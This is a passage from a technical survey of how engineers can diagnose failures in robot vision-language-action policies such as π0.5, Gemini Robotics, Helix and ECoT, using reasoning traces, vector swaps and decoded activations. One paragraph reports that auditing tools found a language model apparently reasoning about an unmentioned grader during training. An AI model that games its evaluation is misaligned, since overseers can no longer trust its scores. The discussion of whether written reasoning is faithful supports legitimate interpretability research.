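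The execution figure is the average of two other categories, unstable grasps and repetition loops, each of which appeared in 32 of π0.5's 35 failures. Yu and Qiu write that each failed trial got one primary category, but the counts overlap heavily. In the snack-packing task, all nine of π0.5's failures count as an unstable grasp, a repetition loop and a state mismatch. The counts can't show which problem came first. A missed grasp could have led to the mismatch and the loop, or the robot could have misjudged the scene and so grasped badly.

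Repetition is especially hard to classify. Yu and Qiu treat it as an execution problem. Xu and colleagues saw π0.5 keep pushing clutter away from an object that was already clear, and they blame a missed transition between subtasks. Black and colleagues describe a robot that opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away, and they blame the planner, which was "easily distracted". Each explanation could be right for its own case. A subtask log would help, because a planner that alternates between "open the drawer" and "close the drawer" leaves a different record from an arm that keeps failing at a single subtask.

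The tests also differed in how π0.5 was likely to fail. Each of Yu and Qiu's tasks had one fixed instruction, so the robot could misjudge the scene but never had to work out which of several tasks the user wanted. Xu and colleagues' chained prompts were difficult mainly because π0.5 had to understand the request, since it usually performed the movements well.

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how much the mix of failures can change with the test. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, they measured how often π0.5 followed the instruction, even if the movement failed, and how often it completed the task.

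| Test setting | Followed the instruction | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 98% | 84% |
| Unfamiliar containers | 94% | 86% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 82% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar objects and surroundings | 62% | 50% |

If every completed task also counts as following the instruction, the difference between the columns is the share of trials in which the robot had the right target but failed physically. That share stays between 8% and 14%, while the share in which the robot didn't follow the instruction rises from 2% to 38%. Language is involved in about an eighth of the failures with familiar objects and about three quarters of those with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. The model and the definitions are the same throughout, so a statement like "π0.5 mostly fails at execution" means little without a description of the test.

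### A release without the planner

Neither study mentions subtask labels in its fine-tuning data or describes π0.5 generating subtasks during the trials, so both probably tested it without that step. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, the page for the version in its open-source robotics library, lists subtask prediction among the components that "were not released upstream", meaning by Physical Intelligence. That version takes images, joint readings and an optional instruction, and outputs only movements. The LeRobot team was working on support for the missing parts. The page lists 328 models that users have fine-tuned from this version.

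The public model is therefore close to the version that came second in Black and colleagues' comparison. The user's instruction goes directly to the executor, with no intermediate text. This is consistent with the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a direct connection from the instruction steered π0.5's arm towards an object's old location. In the full design, the factorization would have given only the subtask that connection, so the instruction could not have bypassed it.

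In the chaining trials, π0.5 failed when it had to divide a long request into steps, which is the subtask planner's job, but it probably had no planner running. The trials are therefore good evidence about the downloadable policy but weak evidence about the full system. π0.5 might still have failed with the planner. Black and colleagues acknowledge that it handles only relatively simple prompts and has limited memory, and a planner trained on household chores would probably need new labels for storage boxes and tea bags.

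Without subtask text, Xu and colleagues had to infer each cause from the arm's movements. When the pepper ends up in the storage box, the policy may have merged the two tasks, or it may have had the right plan and confused the box with the plate. If the policy also predicted subtasks, "put the pepper in the box" would suggest an error in the plan, while "put the pepper on the blue plate" would suggest an error in execution. In that second case, the policy might have confused the two places or defaulted to filling the box.

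### Goal images in π0.7

Physical Intelligence kept subtask text in a later model, π0.7, and added images. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *π0.7* as a "steerable" general-purpose model. In Physical Intelligence's diagram of the model at run time, a high-level policy turns the task instruction into a subtask instruction. A world model, a network that predicts how a scene could look, then turns this into a goal image. These images show the intended result of an intermediate step, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. π0.7 also receives information about the desired quality and speed of the movement.

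A goal image can show choices that a short subtask leaves out. If the subtask is "pick up the plate" and the image shows the clean plate in the gripper when the robot should pick up the other one, an engineer can see that the mistake came before the movement. The text allowed either plate, which suggests that the mistake arose when the world model generated the image.

With the goal image added, the subtask can influence the arm through the image as well as the text. To find out which one the arm follows, an experimenter would have to change each while keeping the other fixed. For example, the arm might follow a goal image showing a plate even after the experimenter changes the text to "pick up the cup".

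In π0.7, the original instruction may also once again affect the robot's movements directly. According to The Decoder, the model receives subtasks and goal images in addition to the short task description that earlier models typically got. If this instruction still reaches the action expert at run time, π0.5's factorization does not hold for π0.7, and a wrong movement under a correct subtask could come from the instruction.

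Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a test version of a service that lets outside developers upload data, fine-tune the company's latest models on its computers and run them through a hosted gateway. They can check a subtask or goal image against the robot's movement only if the gateway returns that subtask or image, and they can run a substitution test only if the gateway also accepts replacements.

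## Gemini Robotics: a planning model above a policy that also reasons in text

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 system can generate two layers of text between the request and the movement, while Hi Robot and π0.5 generate one. A planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, breaks a request into instructions and decides when the robot has finished each one. (ER stands for "embodied reasoning", or reasoning about the physical world.) A VLA policy, also called Gemini Robotics 1.5, carries out the instructions and can generate its own reasoning trace before the robot moves. Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2025) describe both models in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* and claim that the traces make the robot's behavior more interpretable.

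### Where the two layers sit

Let s be the instruction from the ER model and z the policy's trace. Leaving aside the ER model's web searches and its memory of earlier steps, the system is

π(a, z, s | o, g) = π(s | o, g) · π(z | o, s) · π(a | o, s, z)

The ER model supplies the first factor and the policy supplies the other two. The user's request g appears only in the first factor, so it can affect the arm only through the ER model's instruction s, much as in Hi Robot. The last factor contains both s and the trace, because the policy appends the trace to an input that already includes the instruction. The instruction and the images can therefore affect the actions without going through the trace. In π0.5, by contrast, the subtask replaces the instruction.

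The policy can also act without a trace. With "thinking mode" off, it computes its movements from the images and the instruction alone. It is therefore unclear how much the policy relies on the trace when thinking mode is on.

### Packing for London

Abdolmaleki and colleagues use the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London" to explain the system. The table shows how both layers handle this request. The errors in the last column are hypothetical.

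| Stage | What an observer could read | An error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| ER model looks up the trip | The user's itinerary and a weather forecast | A forecast for the wrong week |
| ER model chooses clothes | Its reasoning about what suits the weather | Sandals for a week of rain |
| ER model instructs the policy | "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" | A forgotten item |
| Policy chooses a step lasting a few seconds | "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" | The wrong garment |
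| Policy describes the motion (sometimes) | "move the gripper to the left" | A move away from the jacket |
| ER model checks the result | Its decision that the step is complete | Moving on with the jacket on the floor |

The first two rows give information that Hi Robot's log lacks, since that log shows which object the planner chose but not why. With these rows, an engineer who finds a winter coat in the suitcase can check the forecast. The model retrieved the forecast instead of composing it, so it is a different kind of evidence from the reasoning.

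In a recorded run of the lower layer, Apollo, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, packs objects into a white bag. Each trace has one field for the next step, such as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and another for the motion ("left arm moves forward", and so on for the wrists, head and body). Once the hand has grasped the ball, the next step changes to putting it in the bag. Later, a water bottle slips from the right hand and lands near the left one, and the next trace specifies the left hand for picking it up.

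The traces show that the policy had chosen a sensible step before the bottle slipped, so the drop looks like an execution failure. They can't show why it slipped, because the motion fields include a "power" grasp, which is a grip with the whole hand, but not its force or exact angle. The change of hands also doesn't prove that the text moved the arm, because the bottle was lying next to the left hand and the image alone gave reason to use that hand.

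Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained on recordings from three kinds of robot and on text, images and video from the internet, but in describing this data they don't explain who or what wrote the example traces. The motion fields are formulaic, which suggests that a program derived them from recorded movements, the way Shi and colleagues produced some of Hi Robot's labels. If so, the text could match the arm's movements even if it had no effect on them.

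### Thinking on, thinking off

To measure the effect of the traces, Abdolmaleki and colleagues ran the policy with thinking mode on and off, on multi-step tasks such as sorting clothes by color. They alternated the two versions on the same robot station to keep conditions alike. Scores include partial credit. In one of the simpler tests, hanging a hat on a hook, the robot gets 0.5 for grasping the hat, 0.75 for trying to hang it and 1 for succeeding. They report a "sizable improvement" on the multi-step tasks with thinking on.

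Their explanation is that the trace splits one hard problem into two easier ones. The policy first turns "sort the clothes" into a short step, drawing on its knowledge of language and images, and then turns that step into movement. If this is right, the movement depends on the text of the trace.

The comparison supports part of that explanation. The two conditions differed only in thinking mode, not in training, so something about generating the trace changed what the arm did. But the cause may not be the meaning of the text. The extra computation the network does while generating a trace might help by itself, or the network might have had less training in acting without a trace.

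A substitution test on the trace, like the one researchers ran on another policy, DeepThinkVLA, could distinguish between these explanations. In the bottle example, one could replace "left hand" with "right hand" and see which arm moves. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report no such experiment. They have evidence that thinking raises scores, but none that the arm does what a particular trace says.

This limits the claim about interpretability, for which they offer only "qualitative evidence" from example runs. They write that people can use the traces to inspect the robot's planned actions and predict its next steps. Parada (2025) goes further in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, saying that the policy can explain its thinking, "making its decisions more transparent".

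A trace only has to be consistent with the robot's next movement to help an observer predict it. If the trace names the left hand and the left hand then moves, the observer had a useful warning, whatever caused the movement. Researchers could measure this by counting how often the next movement matches the trace, and by checking whether people who read the trace predict the movement better than people who see only the scene and the instruction. Abdolmaleki and colleagues don't report either measurement. To explain the movement, the trace must also be causally faithful, which they didn't test.

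Even an unproven trace can expose a misunderstanding. In Parada's laundry example, the policy interprets "Sort my laundry by color" as putting white clothes in the white bin and all other colors in the black bin. A user who wanted a separate pile for each color could read this and object before the robot started sorting. A user who only watched the arm would notice the misunderstanding only after several items had gone into the wrong bin.

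### Three systems on eight long tasks

Abdolmaleki and colleagues also tested the planner by changing it while keeping the policy the same. They used eight long tasks on two types of two-armed robot. Sorting trash, avoiding a nut allergen and gathering ingredients for mushroom risotto required web searches. Two tasks required the robot to remember a scene and restore it. The other three were packing a suitcase, moving things from a top shelf to a table, and putting blocks in a drawer in nine steps.

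With thinking on but no planner, the policy scored at most 44% for progress. With the ER model as planner, scores were often near 80%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, as planner, progress on the more complex tasks was only a little over half what it was with the ER model. The 44% is a poor measure of the reasoning traces, because the policy was run without the planner, which handled web searches.

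The researchers then sorted the failures of the two systems that had a planner.

| Type of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | ER model as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Success detection: ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action: the policy doesn't complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from planning. Even with the better planner, planning and success detection accounted for 13 of the 22 points of failure, so the upper layer was still the larger source of failure on these tasks.

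Action failures fell from 13% with Flash as the planner to 9% with the ER model, though the policy was the same. This is surprising because a planner that makes fewer mistakes gives the policy more steps to attempt and so more chances to fail. If the percentages are shares of all steps, the policy failed at about 17% of the steps that Flash planned correctly and about 10% of those that the ER model planned correctly. Perhaps the ER model's instructions suited the policy better, or left objects in easier positions for the next step. Some of the gap could be chance, but either way the rate of action failures isn't a fixed property of the policy.

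The breakdown also has no category for mistakes in the policy's own reasoning. If the ER model sends "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" and the policy writes "pick up the umbrella" in its trace, the result counts as an action failure, although the policy chose the wrong step and may have performed it well. It isn't clear that the policy generated traces in these trials, since Abdolmaleki and colleagues specify "Thinking On" only for the policy that ran alone.

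All of these results come from DeepMind's own tests, and no outside group appears to have replicated them. Any developer could use the ER model from launch, as Byrne and Xia (2025) explain in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, so outsiders could test it above their own policy. But DeepMind gave the VLA policy only to selected partners, so most researchers could not run the comparison with thinking on and off.

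### The 2026 models

DeepMind has since replaced both layers. Version 1.6 of the planner came out in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*, and Gemini Robotics ER 2 followed on July 30. Gemini Robotics 2 replaced the VLA policy the same day. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced its successor on November 10, and Google DeepMind's product page of the same name lists that version as its most advanced VLA model.

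UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that version 2.5 still has an ER model that plans and a VLA model that generates movements. It is less clear whether the policy still generates a trace before it moves. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that version 2 lets robots "reason through every movement", and Google DeepMind's page claims that the robot can explain its approach while it acts. Neither phrase necessarily refers to text that the policy uses to compute the movement. An explanation for the user could be separate from that computation, like Hi Robot's spoken replies. The 1.5 results on thinking are therefore weak evidence about the newer policies.

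Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) describes a safety feature in 2.5 that reviews the robot's reasoning as it acts. In DeepMind's tests, safe completion of tasks rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. These gains are in safety, and they could be just as large if the method never read a written trace.

ER 2 can direct any VLA policy. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it outperformed ER 1.6 when directing a VLA policy on real robots, a VLA policy in simulation, and a person operating the robot by remote control. The last test reverses the one in Hi Robot, where a person did the planning. A skilled operator makes few movement errors, so the remaining failures probably come from the planner. But the operator can also make up for a vague instruction such as "put the cup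 away" by drawing on knowledge of where cups usually go, which a policy may lack.

Hansen and Xu also measured how well ER 2 judges a robot's progress from video. It placed each frame in the correct one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete, 57.4% of the time. It was better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A logged estimate that a task is half done is therefore weak evidence, while a logged time for when to stop pouring is somewhat stronger.

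ER 2 can reason about the next step while the robot carries out the current one. This removes pauses, but the newest text in the log may not describe the movement in the video. If the robot drops a plate while ER 2 is reasoning about the cups, an engineer who matches the log to the video by time alone could conclude that the robot had reached for the wrong object.

With ER 2, DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for models that direct a VLA policy. It tests whether the planner enforces safety rules, monitors the surroundings, predicts whether a task is physically possible and asks a person when it is uncertain. Parada describes one part as refusing unsafe tool calls "from a VLA". This probably means that the planner refuses to make an unsafe call to the policy, because in DeepMind's system the planner calls the policy as a tool. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid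 across the room* instead interprets it as the planner rejecting commands from the policy.

The predictions of feasibility are the most interesting part for diagnosis. Hi Robot's planner had no measure of what its policy could do. If a planner records "this should be possible" before each step, engineers can compare that prediction with the outcome, and repeated wrong predictions about the same skill would show that the planner misjudges what the policy can do. But the benchmark tests only the planner's decisions, not whether the policy's movements follow them.

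Those movements still fail often on delicate tasks. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists DeepMind's success rates for the version 2 policy. An Apollo robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but it screwed one in in only 36% and used a dustpan successfully in 32%. In most of the failed attempts with the bulb, "screw in the light bulb" would have been the correct instruction, so the planner's log would have revealed little about what went wrong. The 9% rate of action failures in the 1.5 tests was measured on those eight tasks and can't be assumed for others.

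In the newest result, Apollo 2 robots at two Mercedes-Benz factories sorted loose parts into trays with a 96% success rate. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) explains that a reasoning model followed the workflow and an action model controlled the arms. The figure is again DeepMind's own, from a pilot, and doesn't show how many of the failures came from each model. DeepMind also uses Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, to help its researchers work out from video why a task failed. Argon writes this analysis afterwards, outside the robot's control system, so it can't have influenced the movement.

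### When the layers disagree

The policy's reasoning trace gives engineers a second record to check. Suppose the ER model's instruction is to pack the rain jacket, and an umbrella ends up in the suitcase. With only the instruction to go on, engineers would call this an execution failure. If the policy wrote "umbrella" in its trace, it probably chose the wrong step. If it wrote "jacket", it may have confused the two objects when moving the arm, or followed some other cue in the image.

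The trace could also name the umbrella while the arm packs the jacket. The task would succeed, so nobody would have a reason to open the log. But the mismatch would be good evidence that the instruction or the image controlled the choice of object, rather than the trace. Engineers who want to know how far to trust the traces should therefore look for mismatches in successful runs too.

The layers can also conflict over timing. The ER model determines when a step is complete, but the policy also changes steps on its own, as it did with the tennis ball. If the bottle slips and the ER model wrongly marks it as in the bag, the ER model might send the next instruction just as the policy is about to go back for the bottle. Every later trace would follow the new instruction, and the log would look as if the policy had abandoned the bottle. Only a record of when each layer changed steps would show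 that the error came from the ER model.

An experimenter can find out which layer controls a choice by making the planning model's instruction and the policy's trace disagree. One test keeps the jacket in the instruction and changes the trace to the umbrella, and a second changes the instruction instead. With ER 2, outside developers can already alter the instructions, because they choose the policy that receives them. To alter the trace, they need a policy that accepts edited text, and DeepMind makes its newest policy available only to partners.

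## Figure's Helix: two systems joined by a vector instead of words

*Helix*, from the humanoid robot company Figure, describes a VLA policy of the same name in which one part resembles a planner and another resembles a controller, but no language passes between them. The planner-like part, System 2, is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that runs 7 to 9 times a second and outputs a single vector, which is a list of numbers. The controller-like part, System 1, is a policy with 80 million parameters that turns this vector and its own camera input into movements 200 times a second. If the robot drops a plate, an engineer can examine the command, the images, the vector and the movements, but there is no text about what the robot was going to do next.

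### From the command to the hand

Let g be the user's command, o the current images and joint readings, and c the vector. Then

c = S2(o′, g)

a = S1(o, c)

Here o′ is the slightly older observation that System 2 used to compute its latest vector. System 1 produces 20 to 30 actions for each new vector, and Figure added a matching delay during training.

The command g appears only in the first line, so if "pick up the plate" and "pick up the cup" lead to different movements in the same scene, the difference must have passed through the vector, as it must pass through the written command in Hi Robot. Unlike a reasoning trace, which is easy to read but may have no effect on the arm, Helix's vector carries whatever effect the command has but is unreadable. System 1 also has its own camera input, so information from the image can bypass the vector.

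Helix does have one output with a plain meaning, an estimate of "percentage task completion" that Figure added to System 1's actions so that the robot can tell when to stop. If the estimate reaches 100% while a dropped plate is still on the floor, the estimate is wrong. But the number doesn't show which task the network was estimating progress on.

### Why the vector needs no meaning

Figure trains both systems together with a regression loss, which penalizes the difference between the predicted movement and the one a human operator made. The error signal passes back from System 1 through the vector into System 2, so training can turn the vector into any code that reduces the error.

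A little algebra shows how free that choice is. Suppose System 1 begins by multiplying c by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix R,

W c = (W R⁻¹)(R c)

A second version of Helix could output R c from System 2 instead of the vector c, where R is an invertible matrix, and use the weights W R⁻¹ in System 1 instead of W. Its vector would contain different numbers, but its movements and loss would be the same. Training on this loss therefore doesn't favor having any particular number stand for "plate" or "left". Figure writes that the vector contains all the "semantic task-relevant information", but training only requires it to contain whatever helps System 1 predict the operator's movement. That could be the identity of an object, a place on the counter, or a habit that suits this kind of kitchen.

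Designers can give the vector a meaning if they want one. *DIAL* (2026) trains System 2's output to match the visual features of the camera image H time steps later:

L = ‖x_t − Enc(o_{t+H})‖²

Here x_t is System 2's output and Enc is the image encoder. An engineer can wait H steps and compare the prediction with what the camera recorded. A large gap means the scene didn't turn out as predicted, but the engineer can't tell from the gap whether the prediction or the movement was wrong.

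### Instructions written from the video

Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating the robots remotely. To pair the recordings with instructions, Figure showed short clips to a vision-language model and asked what instruction it would have given the robot to get the action shown.

Like the invented requests in Hi Robot's data, such a label describes behavior after the fact and doesn't record the reason for it. If an operator moves a mug to get at the plate behind it, the model will probably label the movement "pick up the mug". If an operator means to take the bowl but takes the cup by mistake, the label will name the cup, and the mistake becomes a correct demonstration of picking up a cup. This does little harm to a controller, which only has to learn which movement goes with which command, but it leaves the operators' goals out of the data.

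### Helix 02 adds a layer with readable numbers

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, published a year after the first write-up, extends Helix to the robot's whole body. System 1 now also receives input from palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors, and it outputs a target for every joint. A new network, System 0, turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. System 2 still sends System 1 "semantic latents", so the connection between them is as unreadable as before.

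The new connection between System 1 and System 0 is easier to diagnose because joint targets have a fixed physical meaning. If System 1 sets the elbow to 90 degrees and the elbow stops at 70, the fault lies in System 0 or the motor. If the elbow reaches 90 degrees and the hand still misses the plate, the target was wrong, but the engineer can't tell from the log whether System 1 was aiming for the wrong plate or aimed badly at the right one. The touch sensors also let System 1 do more without any change in the vector, such as tightening a slipping grip.

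In its main demonstration, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher over four minutes in 61 actions. Figure credits it with "implicit error recovery", but the robot leaves no written record of which errors it detected. Both Helix write-ups are company publications with videos that show what the robot can do. Neither reports an independent test or a success rate, so readers can't tell how often the robot fails or what it fails at.

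### GR00T N1, the published counterpart

GR00T N1, NVIDIA's open-weight model for humanoid robots, also has a System 2 and a System 1 connected by numbers instead of words. *GR00T N1* (2025) shows that the model only partly resembles Helix.

| | Helix | GR00T N1 |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 7 billion parameters, 7–9 times a second | 1.34 billion parameters, 10 times a second |
| What it passes on | One vector | A set of vectors from its 12th layer |
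| System 1's own inputs | Camera images and joint readings | Joint readings only |
| System 1's rate | 200 times a second | 120 times a second |

Cui, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHelix*, don't count GR00T N1 as a dual-system model because camera images reach its System 1 only through System 2's features. A substitution test that replaces those features therefore replaces nearly everything System 1 receives about the scene. In Helix, an experimenter could replace the vector while System 1 still received live images, and see whether the arm follows the vector or the images.

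NVIDIA describes the two modules as jointly trained, but it kept the language part of System 2 fixed. The features therefore come from layers that originally learned to process text, which may make them easier to put into words than Helix's vector.

Some of GR00T N1's instructions were also written after the videos they describe. NVIDIA used video generators to turn 88 hours of recordings into 827 hours of synthetic video, with each clip meant to follow an instruction. Another model checked eight frames from each clip, and clips that hadn't followed their instruction got a new caption.

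### Tests that need no words

Even without text to read, an engineer can change Helix's command and see how the vector and the arm respond. Suppose the command changes from "plate" to "cup" and the arm still goes to the plate. If the vector barely changed, System 2 lost the distinction between the commands. Otherwise, System 1 didn't use the change in the vector. Because the numbers have no natural scale, the engineer has to compare the change with how much the vector varies between repeated runs of the same command. As with written subtasks, the test is informative only if the scene allows either action.

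The engineer can also swap vectors between runs, recording the vector for "pick up the plate" and inserting it while the command is "pick up the cup". If the arm goes to the plate, the vector controls the arm's target, but it could represent either the plate itself or the plate's position. The engineer can tell which by exchanging the two objects, inserting the same vector again, and checking whether the arm goes to the plate or to the place where the plate used to be.

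*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports swaps of this kind in three policies, including π0.5. The measure was how far a swap moved the predicted path towards the path for the other object:

E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_o, τ_ref − τ_o⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖²

Here τ_o is the original path, τ_patch the path after the swap and τ_ref the path when the instruction names the other object. E is 0 if the swap doesn't move the path toward τ_ref and 1 if it moves it all the way there. In π0.5, swapping what three neighboring layers pass to the action module gave an E of over 0.7. Inside the vision-language model, the features of the noun in the instruction determined which object the policy chose, while later layers carried information about where to reach. In Helix, one vector has to carry both kinds of information that System 1 needs from System 2, so the effect of swapping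 it would be harder to interpret.

Swaps can also transfer less meaning than they seem to. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced activity inside the action module with a recording from a different task in a different scene. π0.5 then followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and GR00T N1.5, a later version of N1, did so 57.0% of the time. On a real arm, the researchers moved the block 10–15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air, or on a different block if one was there. So the recording had carried a route through space, not an instruction to find the block. This swap was close to the motor output, where one would expect to find a route, so Helix's vector may well be different.

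A vector with a known meaning can steer a robot better than text. In *Reasoning as a Distribution*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) added to π0 a plan vector derived from choices in the demonstrations, such as which of two cubes to grasp. Requesting opposite cubes through the plan vector changed the robot's choice by 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, while requesting them through written reasoning changed it by 0.02. The comparison isn't quite even, because the attempt to give the text an equally well-trained connection to the executor failed. When they changed only the demonstrations, so that the scene no longer determined the choice, the plan's effect rose from 0.19 to 0.65. Vectors, like text, have little influence when the image already determines what to do.

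An engineer can also compare a vector with vectors from runs whose outcome is known. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) trained a policy whose "thoughts" are vectors that a second copy of the model must be able to act on. They plotted these vectors while a robot reached for green socks on its left. When someone threw the socks to the right, the point moved towards the region typical of socks on the right. Such a plot could show whether a robot's vectors reflected a change like this before it failed to grasp an object, although the researchers call similar plots "diagnostic rather than mechanistic proofs".

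### Putting the vector into words

The simplest way to translate the vector into words is to list the words whose own vectors are closest to it. Cui and colleagues did this for a two-part policy they modeled on earlier dual-system models. The closest words mostly restated the instruction, with some noise. While a block slid to the left, the list hardly changed, and "right" always scored above "left". They concluded that the large model was mainly passing on the instruction, which fits their finding that running it once per task worked about as well as running it at every step. But when they removed the large model's image input, the average number of tasks completed in a row fell from 3.45 to 1.77, so the vector may have contained visual information that the word list missed.

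A trained decoder can turn vectors into whole sentences. *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) replaces a written trace of about 250 tokens with six vectors and trains a small language model, the "verbalizer", to turn them into text. The action module uses features from a separate set of tokens that encode the gripper's path. It never receives the text, and it doesn't receive the six vectors directly. A sentence could therefore describe the six vectors accurately while the arm followed something else. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer sometimes produces "plausible but inaccurate descriptions", which don't affect the action. These errors therefore don't harm the robot's performance, but they also can't be detected by their effect on its movement.

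A natural language autoencoder uses one model to turn a network's internal activity h into text, then checks the text by having a second model try to rebuild h from it alone. Researchers use these autoencoders to audit language models. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the autoencoders revealed cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. The best argument for decoded text is that it can bring up something the model's own words leave out. For example, a robot's stated subtask might be "open the dishwasher" while the decoded sentence mentions the drawer.

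Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that rebuilding h only proves that the sentence identifies h. Suppose the first model writes "the drawer is open" whenever the robot is about to grasp a plate. The second model can learn that pairing and rebuild h perfectly, even though the sentence is false. They compare this with written reasoning, where people also mistake text that accompanies a process for a report on it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that its decoder starts from the same base model as the network it describes, so a likely-sounding sentence may come from what both models already expect rather than from h.

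Even an accurate sentence may describe information that doesn't guide the arm. *STAGE* (2026) could read the target's identity from OpenVLA's internal activity, but inserting the activity for a different target moved the action towards that target in only 37% of 100 cases. The paper treats this as a preliminary check.

A sentence decoded from Helix's vector is weaker evidence than a Hi Robot command, because the command is the executor's actual input. The decoded sentence may be better evidence than a reasoning trace that the arm ignores, but only if it describes the vector correctly and the vector drives the movement.

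An experimenter could use the second half of the autoencoder to test both conditions together. They could decode Helix's vector as "pick up the plate", change the sentence to "pick up the cup", rebuild a vector from it and give that vector to System 1. If the arm went to the cup, and similar edits worked across many scenes and objects, there would be some reason to trust the decoded words. Only Figure has the access to try this on Helix. Outside researchers could try it on GR00T N1, though they would have to rebuild a whole set of vectors instead of one.

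## Embodied chain-of-thought: from the 2024 policy to its faster successors

Embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT) gives an engineer a reasoning trace to read, which Helix does not. Developers train a robot policy to write this trace, tied to what it sees, before each action. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024). They started from OpenVLA, an open-source VLA policy that turns one camera image and an instruction into seven action tokens. These tokens encode how far the gripper should move and turn, and whether it should open or close. Because the ECoT policy also writes a trace, each step takes about 350 tokens instead of 7.

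### One trace, field by field

The policy always writes the same fields in the same order. In this slightly shortened trace, a robot has already picked up a mushroom and has to put it in a cup.

| Field | Text | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Put the mushroom in the white cup | A wrong goal |
| Plan | (1) Move to the mushroom, (2) pick it up, (3) move to the cup, (4) put the mushroom in | Missing or misordered steps |
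| Reason for subtask | The mushroom is picked up and the cup comes next | A wrong estimate of progress |
| Subtask | Move to the cup | The wrong step for this moment |
| Reason for move | The cup is positioned below the arm | A misjudged location |
| Move | Move down | The wrong direction |
| Gripper position | [111, 61] | A misjudged hand position |
| Visible objects | White cup [124, 25, 176, 113]; wooden table [13, 21, 241, 248]; wooden table [10, 21, 249, 250] | A mislabeled or missed object |

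The last two fields are pixel coordinates. This trace lists the table twice and leaves out the mushroom. Its move is also wrong, because the cup was in front of the gripper, as the person watching pointed out. An engineer who could read only the subtask would have called this an execution failure, but the trace shows that the subtask was right and the stated direction was wrong.

The policy writes its fields from left to right, so each field can depend on those before it but not on those after it. Here it wrote "move down" before the cup's coordinates, so the written coordinates can't have influenced the written move, even though a reader would naturally take them as evidence for it. The coordinates can only influence the action tokens, which come last.

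Zawalski and colleagues also trained a version that writes the object boxes right after the plan and predicts the next four gripper positions. It succeeded in 60% of 106 trials, compared with 69% for the original order. The predicted positions give an operator a rough preview of the movement, and an engineer can later compare them with the path the arm took.

ECoT's action tokens depend on the image, the instruction and the trace together, so the image and the instruction can each influence the action without going through the trace. π0.5's factorization removes the instruction from the executor's input, but ECoT has nothing that removes it.

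### Reasons for movements already made

Zawalski and colleagues generated these traces automatically from Bridge V2, a dataset of 60,000 demonstrations in which people steered a robot arm by remote control.

1. A vision-language model described the scene in words.
2. An object detector drew boxes around the objects in that description.
3. A script compared the robot's position with its position four time steps later and turned the difference into a phrase such as "move left".
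4. Two more vision models helped locate the gripper in the image.
5. Gemini 1.0, a general-purpose Google model, received the instruction, the scene description and the list of moves. It wrote the plan, the current subtask for each step, and the reasons.

The whole process took seven days for more than 2.5 million time steps.

The prompt in step 5 told Gemini that the robot had completed the task and asked what reasoning "justifies that action choice". It also required the reasoning to be consistent with the recorded movements. If an operator moved the robot left by mistake and then back, Gemini had to give a good reason for both movements. The reasons in the training data therefore justify outcomes that were already known, like the invented requests in Hi Robot's data.

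The move field is different because it comes from the same recorded motion that the action tokens encode. Suppose some operators go around a pot on the left and others on the right. The image doesn't determine the direction, but the move label does, so a policy can lower its training error by using that field. In terms of the earlier inequality, H(z | o, g) is well above zero for the move. The written reasons add much less information, and a policy could learn to produce them without using them to choose actions.

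A policy can write plausible traces for robots on which it never learned to connect traces to actions. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA on data from many robots, but included traces for only one type of arm. When they prompted it with the start of a trace, it described scenes, plans and moves for other robots too. In simulated tests on one of those other robots, the traces contained more errors and the policy did no better than OpenVLA without reasoning.

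### The gain, and a hammer mistaken for a screwdriver

Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 real-robot trials per policy, many with unfamiliar objects or instructions. OpenVLA and ECoT trained on the same robot data. A third policy's written reasoning covered only subtasks, not moves, positions or bounding boxes.

| Policy | Familiar camera view | Unfamiliar camera view |
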